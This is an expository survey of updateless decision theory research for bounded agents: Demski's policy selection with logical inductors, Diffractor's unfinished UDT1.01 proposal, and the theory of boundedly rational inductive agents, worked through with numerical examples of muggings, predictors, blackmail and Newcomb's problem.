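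Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, numbers the decision problems so that in problem *n* the agent can run the inductor for *n* steps. The agent first looks at the prices after only *m* = *f(n)* steps, where *f(n)* is far smaller than *n*. If *f(n)* is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, rounded down, an agent with about a million steps looks at the prices after 20. It uses these early prices to choose a program from a list Πₙ:

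$$\text{best}_n=\arg\max_{p\in\Pi_n}\ E_m\big[\,U(x)\ \big|\ f(x)=m,\ \text{policy}(x)=p\,\big]$$

Here *E_m* is the expected value at the prices after *m* steps, and *U(x)* is the agent's utility in problem *x*. The agent uses these early prices to choose a program, then runs it on the prices after all *n* steps and takes the action the program returns.

The formula refers to an unknown problem *x* because the early market may not yet trade any statement long enough to mention *n*. The early stage therefore chooses for an unspecified problem with *f(x)* = *m*. With the logarithm above and *m* = 20, this could be any problem from number 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. Demski doesn't expect the uncertainty to do much harm, because the program can look up prices that concern the real *n* and act accordingly. To make sure the early prices are good enough for this, he assumes an inductor that even traders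 with exponential running time can't exploit.

### Exploration and a slowly growing list

In a few problems the agent explores by picking a program from the list at random instead of using the best one. Otherwise it might never correct a false belief. In the 5-and-10 problem, for instance, an agent that wrongly expects the $10 option to go badly might always take $5 and never find out. The early stage must not be able to predict when the agent will explore, or the early prices could reflect how a program performs when the agent tries it at random rather than when the agent prefers it. Demski makes exploration unpredictable using statements that refer to their own prices. If the agent explores exactly when a certain statement is true, and the statement is true exactly when its own early price is below 1 cent, the price should settle near 1 cent. The early stage then assigns exploration a probability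 of about 1%.

The list of programs has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one. But if it grows too fast, most of its entries are new, and the early stage estimates their value poorly. Suppose every program is worth 0.5, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of ten estimates will average about 0.65, and the highest of a thousand about 0.82. The agent picks the program with the highest estimate, so the longer the list, the more it tends to pick a program because its value was overestimated.

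Traders can correct these overestimates if the list of programs grows slowly enough. Suppose the programs the agent picks regularly turn out to be worth *δ* less than their estimates. A trader may be unable to tell which program will have the highest estimate, because its orders have to change continuously with the prices. But it can bet that every program whose estimate is within some smaller amount *ε* of the highest is overvalued. A market that no trader can exploit can't keep losing these bets, so the overestimates have to shrink. The trader must be able to check the whole list in the time it has, and *ε* must shrink as *n* grows. Demski thinks some rate of growth for the list very likely satisfies both conditions, but he didn't work one out.

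If the list contains every program, the early stage can choose one that ignores the later prices and reasons by some other method. Policy selection would then be close to Garrabrant's "Son of X", in which an agent rewrites itself into whatever it chooses. Demski points out that the useful programs are mostly much simpler and rely on the inductor for the difficult reasoning. One such program takes the action with the highest expected utility at the later prices, as an updateful agent would. Another looks up the probability that an opponent will cooperate and acts on that.

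Christiano asked in the comments whether the method differs from UDT 2. Demski replied that he could define policy selection precisely, whereas nobody had done so for UDT 2. He added that policy selection is only mostly updateless, to a degree that depends on *f*. He didn't expect it to solve any problem that UDT 2 would get wrong.

### Paying for a digit that is hard to compute

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, policy selection eventually pays Omega as long as the market still cannot compute the digit after *f(n)* steps. The early price of "the digit is odd" is then about 50 cents, and the agent keeps to its choice even when later prices show that the digit is even.

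A slower-growing *f* makes the agent pay for more of the easier digits, but the agent also takes longer to reach sensible policies. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm, the agent needs about a million steps in total before its early stage gets 20 steps. If *f* is the logarithm applied twice, it needs 2 to the power 2²⁰ steps, a number with about 316,000 digits. Demski regards this as a real trade-off. An agent willing to pay for an easily computed digit has to take seriously other possibilities that a little more thought would rule out.

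Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the start and deciding immediately how to respond to each one. Demski answered that the inductor's first prices are too inaccurate for the agent to recognize a mugging, let alone choose a response. He also doubted that information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore. He thought the agent should choose early on how its action should depend on each piece of information, with ignoring it as only one option.

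### A predictor with less time than the agent

Agent Simulates Predictor also has a version for logical inductors. The agent runs its inductor for *n* steps, and the predictor runs hers for only *g(n)* < *n* steps. She fills the opaque box if her inductor assigns at least 95% probability to the agent taking one box. The stronger axioms that helped the predictor in the proof-based version matter less here, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems.

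An agent that acts directly on its final prices ends up with only $1,000, as in the original problem. Policy selection avoids this if *f(n)* is small enough compared with *g(n)*. The early stage chooses a program before it can work out the forecast, but the predictor has enough time to work out that choice. Suppose *n* is a million and the predictor runs for 1,000 steps. An early stage of 20 steps can't anticipate the forecast, so it treats the forecast as depending on its choice. If the early stage ran for 32,000 steps instead, it could look up the forecast, and the agent would go back to taking both boxes.

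With a 95% cutoff, the agent does best by taking one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise. The opaque box is then always full, and the extra $1,000 the agent sometimes collects adds about $50 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to her confidence, say $10,000 for each percentage point, the agent should always take one box, because taking both boxes one percentage point more often costs it $10,000 and gains it only $10 on average.

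These results assume that the predictor has learned to forecast accurately. Its prices become reliable in the long run if the agent settles on one behaviour, but they may be wrong at any early point, so the agent may lose money even with a suitable *f*.

Demski applies the same reasoning to an agent whose creator ran it only because it would predictably plant flowers. The agent gets nothing from planting flowers and would rather not do it, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. It chooses to plant them if *f(n)* is small enough that it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists. This may be impossible to arrange, because an agent that starts with axioms about itself or with sensory data can infer that it exists before it chooses a policy, and it then has no reason to plant anything.

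### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 when exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent will pay when it gets the letter. Suppose the disaster has a probability of 1% and costs $1,000,000. An updateful evidential agent reasons from the letter that if it pays, there has been no disaster, and if it refuses, there has been one. So it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether the disaster struck.

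The early stage compares the two policies before the agent sees a letter. If the agent would refuse, the letter comes only when there is a disaster, and the agent's average loss is $10,000. If the agent would pay, the letter comes whenever there is no disaster, so the agent also loses $1,000 in 99% of cases, and its average loss rises to $10,990. The disaster is equally likely either way, so policy selection eventually settles on refusing.

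To represent this with inductors, Demski has the predictor simulate a copy of the agent. The predictor adds the letter to the theorems and other facts that the copy's inductor receives, sees how the copy responds, and then decides whether to send the real agent a letter.

Demski gives no condition on *f* for this result, but his argument seems to need the early stage to choose before the letter arrives. If the early prices already reflected the letter, refusing would look like a sign of disaster, as it does to the updateful agent. No amount of information about the disaster itself would give the early stage a reason to prefer paying. If it knew that there had been a disaster, an agent that would pay would get no letter and an agent that would refuse would get one and ignore it, so the two policies would cost the same. If it knew that there had been no disaster, refusing would save $1,000.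 XOR blackmail is therefore less sensitive to *f* than counterfactual mugging, where the agent refuses as soon as the early stage learns that the digit is even.

### What the method leaves open

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", although he thinks it solves more problems at once than any other trick he knows of. He gives no rule for choosing *f*, and the right stopping point depends on the problem, so Dai's worry about how long to run the early stage remains. Demski's results describe what the agent will do eventually, and a slow-growing *f* delays that further. He is also fairly sure that the method fails in Troll Bridge, a problem where the result of crossing a bridge depends on whether the agent is exploring.

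Problems with several players are even less clear. Demski thinks two agents of this kind might learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each agent estimates how likely the other is to cooperate, then cooperates with a probability one percentage point higher. If both estimates start at 60%, each agent cooperates 61% of the time, the estimates rise to match, and cooperation keeps increasing until it is almost certain. But each agent could do better by cooperating slightly less often than the other expects, so this isn't a stable equilibrium. Demski guesses that the agents might stay close to it anyway. He expects the result to change a lot if they use different functions *f*.

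An agent that uses policy selection may also have little reason to replace its program with another that runs about as fast, because it could use the inductor to predict what the other program would do and then do the same. Demski expects that someone could prove such a result, but he doesn't find it very satisfying because the agent is still committed to a program it chose early. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about its policy without wanting to undo its earlier choices.

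Richard Ngo later suggested adding another level, in which the agent would run the inductor for *f(f(n))* steps and use those prices to decide how the prices after *f(n)* steps should choose the program. With the base-2 logarithm and a million steps, the prices after about four steps would determine how the agent used the prices after 20. Martín Soto replied that his own work on logically updateless choice had tried adding such levels. They better protect the agent from acting on facts it should have ignored, but they also give more influence to a very early stage, whose decisions are sillier. In the discussion of his *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that no rule can tell every agent which later information its actions should depend on. The answer depends on the agent's prior, and the agent has to choose before it knows whether using the information will help. Demski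 would rather start from human intuitions about what an agent should be updateless about.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* examines self-modification in an agent that makes calculation errors. The third theorem of Demski and colleagues assumes that an agent using UDT 1.0 judges its next choice at least as good as any it could name in advance. The paper weakens this assumption. If the agent may undervalue its next choice by up to *ε*, modifying itself can look better than the best alternative by at most *ε*, as long as the other assumptions hold exactly. The paper then argues that a learning agent with a logical inductor can make the average of such errors shrink towards zero. This argument assumes either that the agent's choices on different observations are statistically independent, or a weaker condition that may leave the agent with a policy that isn't the best overall. The alternative is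 to make the agent keep exploring. Even if the argument is correct, the agent could still make a large error in any particular decision, including one in which it rewrites itself permanently.

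## Acting well without a complete policy: the UDT1.01 proposal

The series *UDT1.01*, by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, describes an attempt to help Demski and Soto turn UDT into an algorithm. The name places the proposal between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. An agent using UDT1.01 chooses one action at a time, but it also estimates how it would act in other situations and how its present choice affects them.

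The series is unfinished. *UDT1.01* announces ten parts, with the algorithm in the eighth. The series began in March 2024, but in December 2025 the index still listed only five parts, and the rest do not appear to have come out since. The five posts explain the model, the reasoning behind the algorithm and a way of giving an agent usable early beliefs. They do not contain the algorithm, the proof that it is optimal or a full list of the assumptions the proof needs. The later tiling results of Demski and colleagues are separate from the series.

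### Plannable and unplanned observations

A plannable observation is one for which the agent can write down a response in advance, such as "Omega asks for $100". An unplanned observation is anything else the agent learns that affects what it does. Many unplanned observations come from the agent's own calculations. For example, to decide whether to pay Omega, it must estimate how much paying would change what Omega does on heads. The estimate works like an observation because a different estimate might have led to a different action. But the agent's policy has no entry for it.

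Adding entries for such estimates makes the problem worse. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations needs a table of 1,024 responses. If filling in the table takes 100 calculations, each with a yes-or-no result, and the agent plans for these results too, the table grows to 2¹¹⁰ rows, or more than 10³³. To fill in the new rows, the agent needs new estimates that it also has no planned response to, such as what paying would achieve in a case where it had calculated that paying achieves little.

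So every agent has to react to some information without a plan. Diffractor proposes a minimum standard for these reactions. The agent should never expect to do worse than if it had committed in advance to an action that depends only on plannable observations. The agent in Agent Simulates Predictor fails this standard because it would have done better by committing to taking one box than by reacting to its simulation.

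### Local affineness

No policy does well in every environment, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes all others. Diffractor thinks work on UDT stalled because people were trying to handle every environment, and looks for a smaller class of environments that an agent could learn to handle.

Imagine a bank that decides whether to lend by predicting whether the agent will repay. Let *r* be the probability that the agent would repay after a good year, and *s* the probability that it would repay after a bad one. Suppose the bank lends with probability

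$$0.2+0.5r+0.3s$$

If the agent switches from never repaying after a good year to always repaying, its chance of a loan rises by 50 percentage points, whatever it would do after a bad year. An environment is locally affine if the probability of every next observation is a constant plus a separate term for each of the agent's decisions, as the chance of a loan is here.

Now suppose the bank lends only if it predicts repayment in both kinds of year, so the probability of a loan is *rs*. The same switch adds nothing to that probability if *s* is 0 and 100 percentage points if *s* is 1. This environment is not locally affine, and the agent cannot tell what repaying after a good year is worth until it knows what it would do after a bad one.

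An agent that expects to follow a particular policy can still approximate such an environment by a locally affine one. When *r* and *s* are both close to 0.9, the probability *rs* is approximately 0.9*r* + 0.9*s* − 0.81. The approximation fails when they are far from 0.9. At *r* = *s* = 0, it gives −0.81, which cannot be a probability. Diffractor calls an environment *strongly* locally affine if no policy produces impossible values like this.

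Local affineness concerns the probabilities of observations. UDT 1.0 is sure to find the best policy only if expected utility also splits into separate terms, and it may not. In the Surprise Game, an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability *p* that the agent fights. All these probabilities change in proportion to *p*, but the agent's expected utility is

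$$0.5(1-p)+p(1-p)=0.5+0.5p-p^2$$

This is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. Always playing safe gives 1/2, and always fighting gives 0.

Diffractor suggests that the agent estimate its own probability of fighting, *p*, and then take whichever action it would be better to do slightly more often. Expected utility changes with *p* at the rate 0.5 − 2*p*, so the agent fights if its estimate is below 1/4 and plays safe if it is above. If a logical inductor supplies the estimate, it can't stay on either side of 1/4 for long, because the agent's behaviour would prove it wrong. The estimate should hover near 1/4, and the agent should fight about a quarter of the time without using random numbers.

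This works only if the monster can't predict the agent better than the agent predicts itself. A monster that could repeat the calculation would be ready for every fight, and the agent would average 3/8, less than it gets by playing safe.

The method can also stop at a poor policy. If the bank lends with probability *rs* and the agent expects never to repay, a small increase in either *r* or *s* alone changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to start repaying. UDT 1.1 would compare whole policies and find the better one. Diffractor expects such dead ends to matter less when a policy has very many parts, because similar step-by-step methods train neural networks well without guaranteeing the best solution. Their success with neural networks is a reason to try the method, but weak evidence about problems that contain predictors, where the best policy may require several changes at once.

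### Influence measures

In the first bank's formula, 0.5 and 0.3 are the influences of the agent's two decisions on whether it gets a loan. The same idea applies to any locally affine environment. With two actions and two possible observations, labelled 0 and 1, the probability that observation 1 comes next after a history *h* is

$$P(1\mid h)=c_h+\sum_{h'}m_h(h')\,\pi(h')$$

Here a history is the sequence of observations so far, *π(h′)* is the probability that the agent takes action 1 after history *h′*, and *c_h* is a constant. The number *m_h(h′)* may be negative. Its absolute value is the influence of the decision at *h′* on what happens after *h*, and the influence measure of *h* lists these values for every *h′*. A value of 0.03 means that switching the action at *h′* changes the probability of the next observation after *h* by three percentage points.

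With influence measures, we can ask whether an agent will be stuck forever with commitments it made when it knew very little. If utilities run from 0 to 1, events after a given history can change the agent's total expected utility by at most the prior probability of reaching that history. The agent's decision there can also change expected utility through its effect on the very first observation, but by at most the decision's influence on that observation. Suppose that influence is 3%. If the agent had a 10% chance of reaching its present situation, it will usually do best to concentrate on that situation. If the chance was only 0.1%, the effect on the first observation may well matter more. This is only a rough guide, since the decision can also influence everything between the first observation and the present.

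The worst case is an environment that rewards one complete policy and punishes any departure from it. If this environment is in the agent's prior, evidence may never allow the agent to disregard it, because the agent can always suppose that it is in a hypothetical on which the reward depends. With 1,000 decisions, each has an influence of 1 on the reward as long as the agent obeys in all the others. The locally affine approximation then assigns a probability of 1 − 1,000 = −999 to a reward if the agent disobeys in every decision, so the approximation is not strongly locally affine.

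In a strongly locally affine environment, the influences on any one observation can add up to at most 1. Otherwise some policy would push its probability below 0 or above 1. Let *D* be the set of histories where the agent's influence on the first observation is greater than the probability *μ* of getting there. The expected number of times the agent finds itself in *D* is

$$\sum_{h\in D}\mu(h)\ \le\ \sum_{h\in D}|m_{\varnothing}(h)|\ \le\ 1$$

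where ∅ is the empty history at the start. So the agent should expect its first moments to control its decisions at most about once. But this is an average, and an agent whose life takes a course it thought very improbable might still defer to its first beliefs at every step.

To rule that out, Diffractor suggests proving a stronger property. For every infinite history, and every earlier point *b*,

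$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n}\frac{|m_b(h_{1:i})|}{\mu(h_{1:i})}=0$$

where *h*₁:ᵢ is the first *i* observations. Each time the influence exceeds the probability, it adds more than 1 to the sum, so the fraction of such times must shrink to zero. An agent with this property would outgrow its early commitments. The published parts do not prove that UDT1.01 has it.

### When to defer to earlier beliefs

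Waiting before choosing usually helps, because a later choice can depend on more information. If *u(a)* is the uncertain utility of action *a*, then

$$\max_a E[u(a)]\ \le\ E\big[\max_a u(a)\big]$$

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of choosing after learning what each action is worth. Diffractor argues that a logical inductor will come to expect this advantage from waiting, provided the agent values committing to an action now no more than it expects to value that action later. This condition fails if an opponent can see a commitment the agent makes now but can't predict the agent's later choice, or if the agent can foresee that its later estimates will be wrong.

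UDT1.01 therefore adds up four kinds of term, and they don't all use the same beliefs:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, such as an earlier decision to lend to it, the agent uses the beliefs of the past self that the prediction affected.
- For effects on other branches, such as a payment when a coin lands the other way, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which branch it was in.
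- A correction covers cases where an earlier self expected the later one to overlook the special power of early commitments.

Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 0.5% chance that Omega would pay it on heads. A policy of paying then has an expected benefit of ½ × 0.005 × $10,000 = $25 and an expected cost of $50, so the agent should refuse. Before the toss, it watches Omega pay many other people and raises the chance to 90%, which makes the expected benefit $4,500. After the coin lands tails, the agent knows that it will get nothing, but it still pays because UDT1.01 uses its beliefs from just before the toss.

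An even earlier self would be a worse guide, and would have preferred to learn more before committing. A self from after the toss sees no reason to pay. The agent also can't consult the self that saw heads, because that self couldn't bind it. When the branches differ on a mathematical question, there may be no fact about what the other self would believe.

The agent can abandon such a commitment. Suppose it learns after the toss that it needs the $100 for medicine worth $100,000 to it. The agent uses its current beliefs to calculate the cost of paying, which is $50,000 after weighting by the one-half chance of tails. This is far more than $4,500, so the agent keeps the money.

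Diffractor claims that, under the unpublished assumptions, whatever mixture of methods the agent uses after a plannable observation, it expects to do at least as well by adding a little UDT1.01 as by adding a little of any other method. If this is true, the agent could replace its whole method with UDT1.01 step by step without ever expecting to do worse. But Diffractor describes the assumptions as worryingly strong, and nobody can check the claim without seeing them.

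### How much calculation this saves

The agent can save more work by not tracking how its decisions bring about their effects. The idea comes from infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of agents that plan for the worst case among a set of environments. When such an agent updates, it keeps the probability of having reached its situation and the expected utility it would have had otherwise, so its earlier and later selves agree about what to do.

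In counterfactual mugging, the agent needs to know that paying adds $5,000 to its expected payoff from heads, but not how Omega makes its prediction. It could even learn from experience that a habit such as keeping secrets tends to help, without working out in which situations it helps.

The table gives rough counts of the numbers needed to describe an environment, based on Diffractor's formulas for two actions and yes-or-no observations.

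| What the agent keeps track of | 10 observations | 20 observations |
|---|---|---|
| How every policy affects every observation | more than 10³¹¹ | a number with over 315,000 digits |
| How each decision affects each observation (local affineness) | about 4 million | about 4 trillion |
| How each future decision affects present expected utility | about 2,000 | about 2 million |

The reduction is enormous, but the number in the last row still doubles with every new observation and reaches about 10³⁰ at 100 observations. To reduce it further, the agent would have to treat many situations as alike, and Diffractor did not find a principled way to group them.

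### Early beliefs about new questions

An agent that defers to an earlier self will often need that self's opinion on questions the earlier self never considered. Its early beliefs therefore have to work as a procedure that can give sensible answers to new questions, even long afterwards.

A standard logical inductor can't do this. A trader's bets on one statement may depend on the price of any other, so the agent can't work out one price without working out all of them. By a given day, the traders have also bet on too few statements to cover every combination of action and situation. Finally, preventing traders from overspending would require knowing what each one would bet on every question that might come up.

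Diffractor's solution is to group statements by length. A trader betting on a statement may look only at prices of statements of the same length or shorter, and only from the same day or earlier. To find the price of a statement of length 12 on day 20, the agent has to solve at most 12 × 20 = 240 groups of prices, one for each length from 1 to 12 on each day from 1 to 20. It can ignore the infinitely many longer statements.

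Each trader also carries its money up the hotel. On each floor, it can bet only what it brought from below or left there the day before. It then leaves some of the remainder for the next day and takes the rest upstairs. The bank pays any winnings on the ground floor.

Other arrangements work too. The statements, each paired with a day, must fall into groups, with a rule about which groups may use prices from which others. Diffractor gives five conditions:

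1. Each group has only finitely many groups below it, so the agent can finish calculating the prices it depends on.
2. There is always another group above, so a trader can always pass its spare money on.
3. Each group contains at least one statement and only finitely many.
4. Prices on one day never depend on prices from a later day.
5. Each day has a lowest group, below all the others for that day, where traders can collect their winnings.

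These conditions make every price computable, but finding the prices still takes a lot of computation. If statements are strings of 0s and 1s, floor 40 of the hotel can hold about a trillion of them, and the agent has to find all their prices together.

### Thinking time proportional to question length

An early self with unlimited time to think about a new question might calculate exactly what the agent wanted it to ignore, but it needs some time just to read the question. Diffractor therefore lets thinking time grow in proportion to the question's length. In the hotel, each trader can prepare its bets on a statement for at most a base amount of time that depends on the day, plus an amount proportional to the statement's length.

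One trillion has 13 digits and one quadrillion has 16, so a question about the quadrillionth digit of pi gets less than 25% more time than one about the trillionth. Neither amount of time is nearly enough to compute the digit. The early self therefore still gives "odd" a probability of about one half, and the agent pays Omega, although under this rule its payments can depend on how Omega words the question.

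The same limit could help a powerful agent deal with a weak one that cooperates only with partners whose reasoning it can follow. The powerful agent could let its early self decide, using a short argument that the weak agent can check.

One commenter objects that the difficulty of computing the digit doesn't matter, only whether the agent trusts Omega not to have computed it beforehand. Trust would matter in a real encounter, but Nesov's puzzle stipulates that Omega is honest, and the agent still needs to know how much its early self may calculate.

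### What still goes wrong

Diffractor could not get UDT1.01 to work with a logical inductor, partly because of the hotel's rules. Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weaker form of the "no Dutch book" standard, under which nobody should be able to offer an agent a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. Suppose an agent's expected utility is 0.4, but it expects tomorrow's estimate to average 0.6. A trader could normally profit from the mismatch and so correct it. In the hotel, the statement about tomorrow's estimate may be on a higher floor, where the trader isn't allowed to look. Merging the lower floors helps only with short statements. Diffractor had relied on this kind of argument to show that an agent would want to adopt a particular algorithm, and did not find a replacement.

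Influence estimates are also easy to distort, because traders can move a price a long way with a fraction of a cent if nobody bets against them. Traders could therefore spend very little to make thousands of the agent's later decisions all appear to have a large effect on its early prospects. This would lock in early mistakes. Diffractor suggests auctions in which a trader must put down money for each influence it claims and can't recover that money until the next day. A trader with limited money could then exaggerate only a few influences at a time. Nobody has worked out how to build these auctions into the inductor.

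Prices on very high floors are also unreliable. A trader that starts with $1 and leaves half its money on each floor has about a tenth of a cent left after ten floors. A trader that saved its money for the higher floors could outbid it there and set bad prices. Sound traders can save too, but then they wait a long time to get their money back and can't correct prices on most days.

Diffractor is fairly confident that, in the long run, prices on day *n* can be sensible for statements up to any fixed multiple of *n* in length. For statements much longer than that, an early self's answers may be worthless. A distant future self could safely ignore those answers only if the early self also believed that decisions so far in the future had almost no influence on it.

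## Learning which decision rules pay

In the proposals so far, the agent evaluates policies using beliefs it formed before it knew much, and poor early beliefs cause many of their problems. An agent that faces a series of decisions could instead try out different decision rules and keep the ones that produce good results. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines what it means to do this rationally with limited computation.

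In each round the agent sees a finite list of options, takes one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize the present reward and ignores any effect on later rounds. The theory does not specify what rewards the other options would have given.

One reason for this omission is a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option is worth ½ for certain. The other is worth 1 if the agent's program takes the sure ½ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent can't choose the better option, because if it knew it would take the sure ½, the other option would be worth 1, and if it knew it would take the other option, that option would be worth 0. The usual measure of learning, regret, compares the agent's reward with what an alternative would have received. A deterministic agent has a regret of ½ in every round whichever option it takes, even though the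 sure ½ is the most it can get.

### Promises and records

Besides taking an option, the agent states an estimate *eₜ* of its reward *rₜ*. A hypothesis has the same form: in each round it recommends an option and promises a reward *hₜ*. The agent considers a fixed class of hypotheses, usually all those that a program can compute within some time limit that may grow with *t*. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent, here "inductive agent" for short, if it meets two requirements. It must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

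$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0$$

The other requirement concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent rejects a hypothesis in round *t* if *hₜ* > *eₜ*. If it does so in infinitely many rounds, there must be a set *M* of test rounds, in which the agent took the recommended option, such that the hypothesis's record

$$\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

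goes to minus infinity as *T* runs through the rounds of rejection. The paper's short version is that the agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often. The formal definition demands this only for hypotheses that keep promising more than the agent expects.

An agent can meet either requirement trivially, by always estimating 0 so that it never overestimates, or by always estimating 1 so that it never rejects a hypothesis. Together, the requirements determine how the agent acts in the adversarial offer. The hypothesis "take the sure ½, promise ½" always earns what it promises, so its record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, then, the agent's estimates are at least ½. To avoid overestimating, it must earn ½ on average, so it takes the sure option in almost every round.

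The same argument proves a more general result, which I'll call the guarantee theorem. Suppose that in each round some option guarantees a reward of at least *Lₜ*, and an efficient program can identify that option and compute *Lₜ*. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of *Lₜ*.

The agent needs promises because average rewards alone can favor a worse rule. Suppose the options are numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the number it picks. One rule always picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above ½, or the largest if none is above ½. If the agent tries the better rule mostly when every number is small, the worse rule will have the higher average. A hypothesis that promises exactly the largest number avoids this problem, because the agent compares each reward with the largest number available in that round.

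### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account and bids either the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time.

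Suppose the agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on the next binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. The safe hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises 0.6, while the digit hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Each starts with a balance of 1 and receives 0.2 per round for these few rounds. The first six binary digits after the point are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

| Round | Balance of digit hypothesis | Its bid | Bid of safe hypothesis | Agent takes | Reward |
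|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | digit | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | sure 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | sure 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | digit | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | sure 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | sure 0.6 | 0.6 |

After two tests the digit hypothesis has a record of −1.8. It was unlucky, since the digit was 1 in rounds 3 and 6, when the agent didn't bet on it. But if the digits average ½, it will still lose at least 0.1 per test on average, because it has to bid at least 0.6 to win the bidding. Once its allowance has shrunk to 0.001 per round, the allowance covers at most about one test every hundred rounds.

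Balances never fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the money it has handed out. The average overestimation per round therefore can't exceed the average handout, which tends to zero. Each hypothesis still receives an unlimited amount of money over time. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate but can't afford to win must have lost all that money in tests, which is the record the definition requires.

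One allowance that works is 1/(*ni*²) for hypothesis number *i* in round *n*, starting after round *i*. The allowances over a million rounds then add up to less than 24, so the average overestimation is below 0.00003. But the tenth hypothesis would need more than 10²² rounds to save enough from its allowance for a bid of 0.5. Replacing *n* with √*n* in the formula cuts this to about 800 rounds, but raises the upper bound on average overestimation after a million rounds to about 0.003. The theorems hold for both allowances, so we can learn very little from them about how the agent will do in its first million decisions.

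Running the agent takes slightly more time than running its hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes time at most proportional to *g(t)*, the agent takes time proportional to *g(t)q(t)*, where *q* can grow as slowly as the designer likes but must keep growing as new hypotheses join the auction. The agent needs some extra time if it keeps facing real choices with estimates below 1. Otherwise, a hypothesis could simulate the agent, always recommend an option the agent doesn't choose, and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would keep rejecting it without ever testing it.

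A bounded-optimal program is the best program for its machine, but it is usually very hard to find. An inductive agent is easy to specify, although it may behave badly for a long time.

### Lotteries and digits of pi

Suppose that one option in each round is a lottery, that an efficient program can identify it and compute its mean *μₜ*, and that the payoffs are independent. Then, with probability 1, the agent's average reward is at least the average of these means in the limit.

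The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the lottery and promises slightly less than the lottery's mean, *μₜ* − *ε*. If the agent rejected this hypothesis infinitely often, it would have to keep testing it. By the law of large numbers, the tests would add about *ε* on average to the hypothesis's record, which would rise instead of falling. So the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *μₜ* − *ε*, however small *ε* is, and its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate in the long run.

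A similar theorem covers payoffs that are fixed but hard to predict. A sequence counts as random if no program within a certain time limit can select infinitely many of its members in advance so that their average differs from the average of their means. The time limit must be long enough to include the agent's own program. An agent that could compute the digits of pi might test the digit hypothesis only when the digit was 0, and so collect misleading evidence against it. An agent that can't predict the digits can't bias its tests this way, and the proof works as before.

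For example, suppose the agent chooses in round *t* between a sure payoff of *xₜ* and a bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. It learns to bet when *xₜ* is below ½ and to take the sure payoff when *xₜ* is above ½. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that these digits are unpredictable in the required sense, which nobody has proved. The theorem allows the agent to bet badly at first.

### Games between inductive agents

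Suppose two inductive agents play the same finite game in every round. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with one fixed move, whatever the other player does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, the traditional name for a result showing that a game has a wide range of possible outcomes. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, and whatever hypotheses the players consider, some pair of inductive agents comes arbitrarily close to that pattern in the long run. Conversely, the guarantee theorem implies that every inductive agent gets at least its maximin payoff on average, provided the hypotheses it considers include the simplest fixed ones.

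The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the proof of the other half works. Dividing the earlier payoffs by three gives each player 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner 0. The maximin payoff is 1/3. Both agents cooperate in nearly every round and always estimate a payoff of ½. In a few rounds, chosen at random so that no hypothesis can predict them, one agent tests a move and the other defects, which is the worst reply for the first. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 gets only 1/3 in these tests. Its record falls by about 0.57 each time, so the agent may reject it forever. Cooperation earns 2/3 in the other rounds, so neither agent overestimates.

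In the usual folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate because they fear punishment later. These agents care only about the current round, and they cooperate because defecting has gone badly whenever they tested it. But the proof constructs the tests so that defecting goes badly, and an agent that defected in an ordinary round would get 1. The theorem shows that the definition allows cooperation, but also patterns that give both players barely more than 1/3. It doesn't show that two agents built separately would learn to cooperate.

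### Newcomb's problem with closed and open boxes

Oesterheld and colleagues conclude from the guarantee theorem that inductive agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If $1,001,000 counts as a reward of 1 and the predictor is always right, taking one box pays 0.999 and taking both pays 0.001. Following the hypothesis "take one box, promise 0.999" always yields the promised reward, so the agent has to average 0.999, which requires taking one box almost every time. If the predictor errs independently in 1% of rounds, the average rewards are 0.989 for one box and 0.011 for both, and the lottery theorem leads to the same behaviour.

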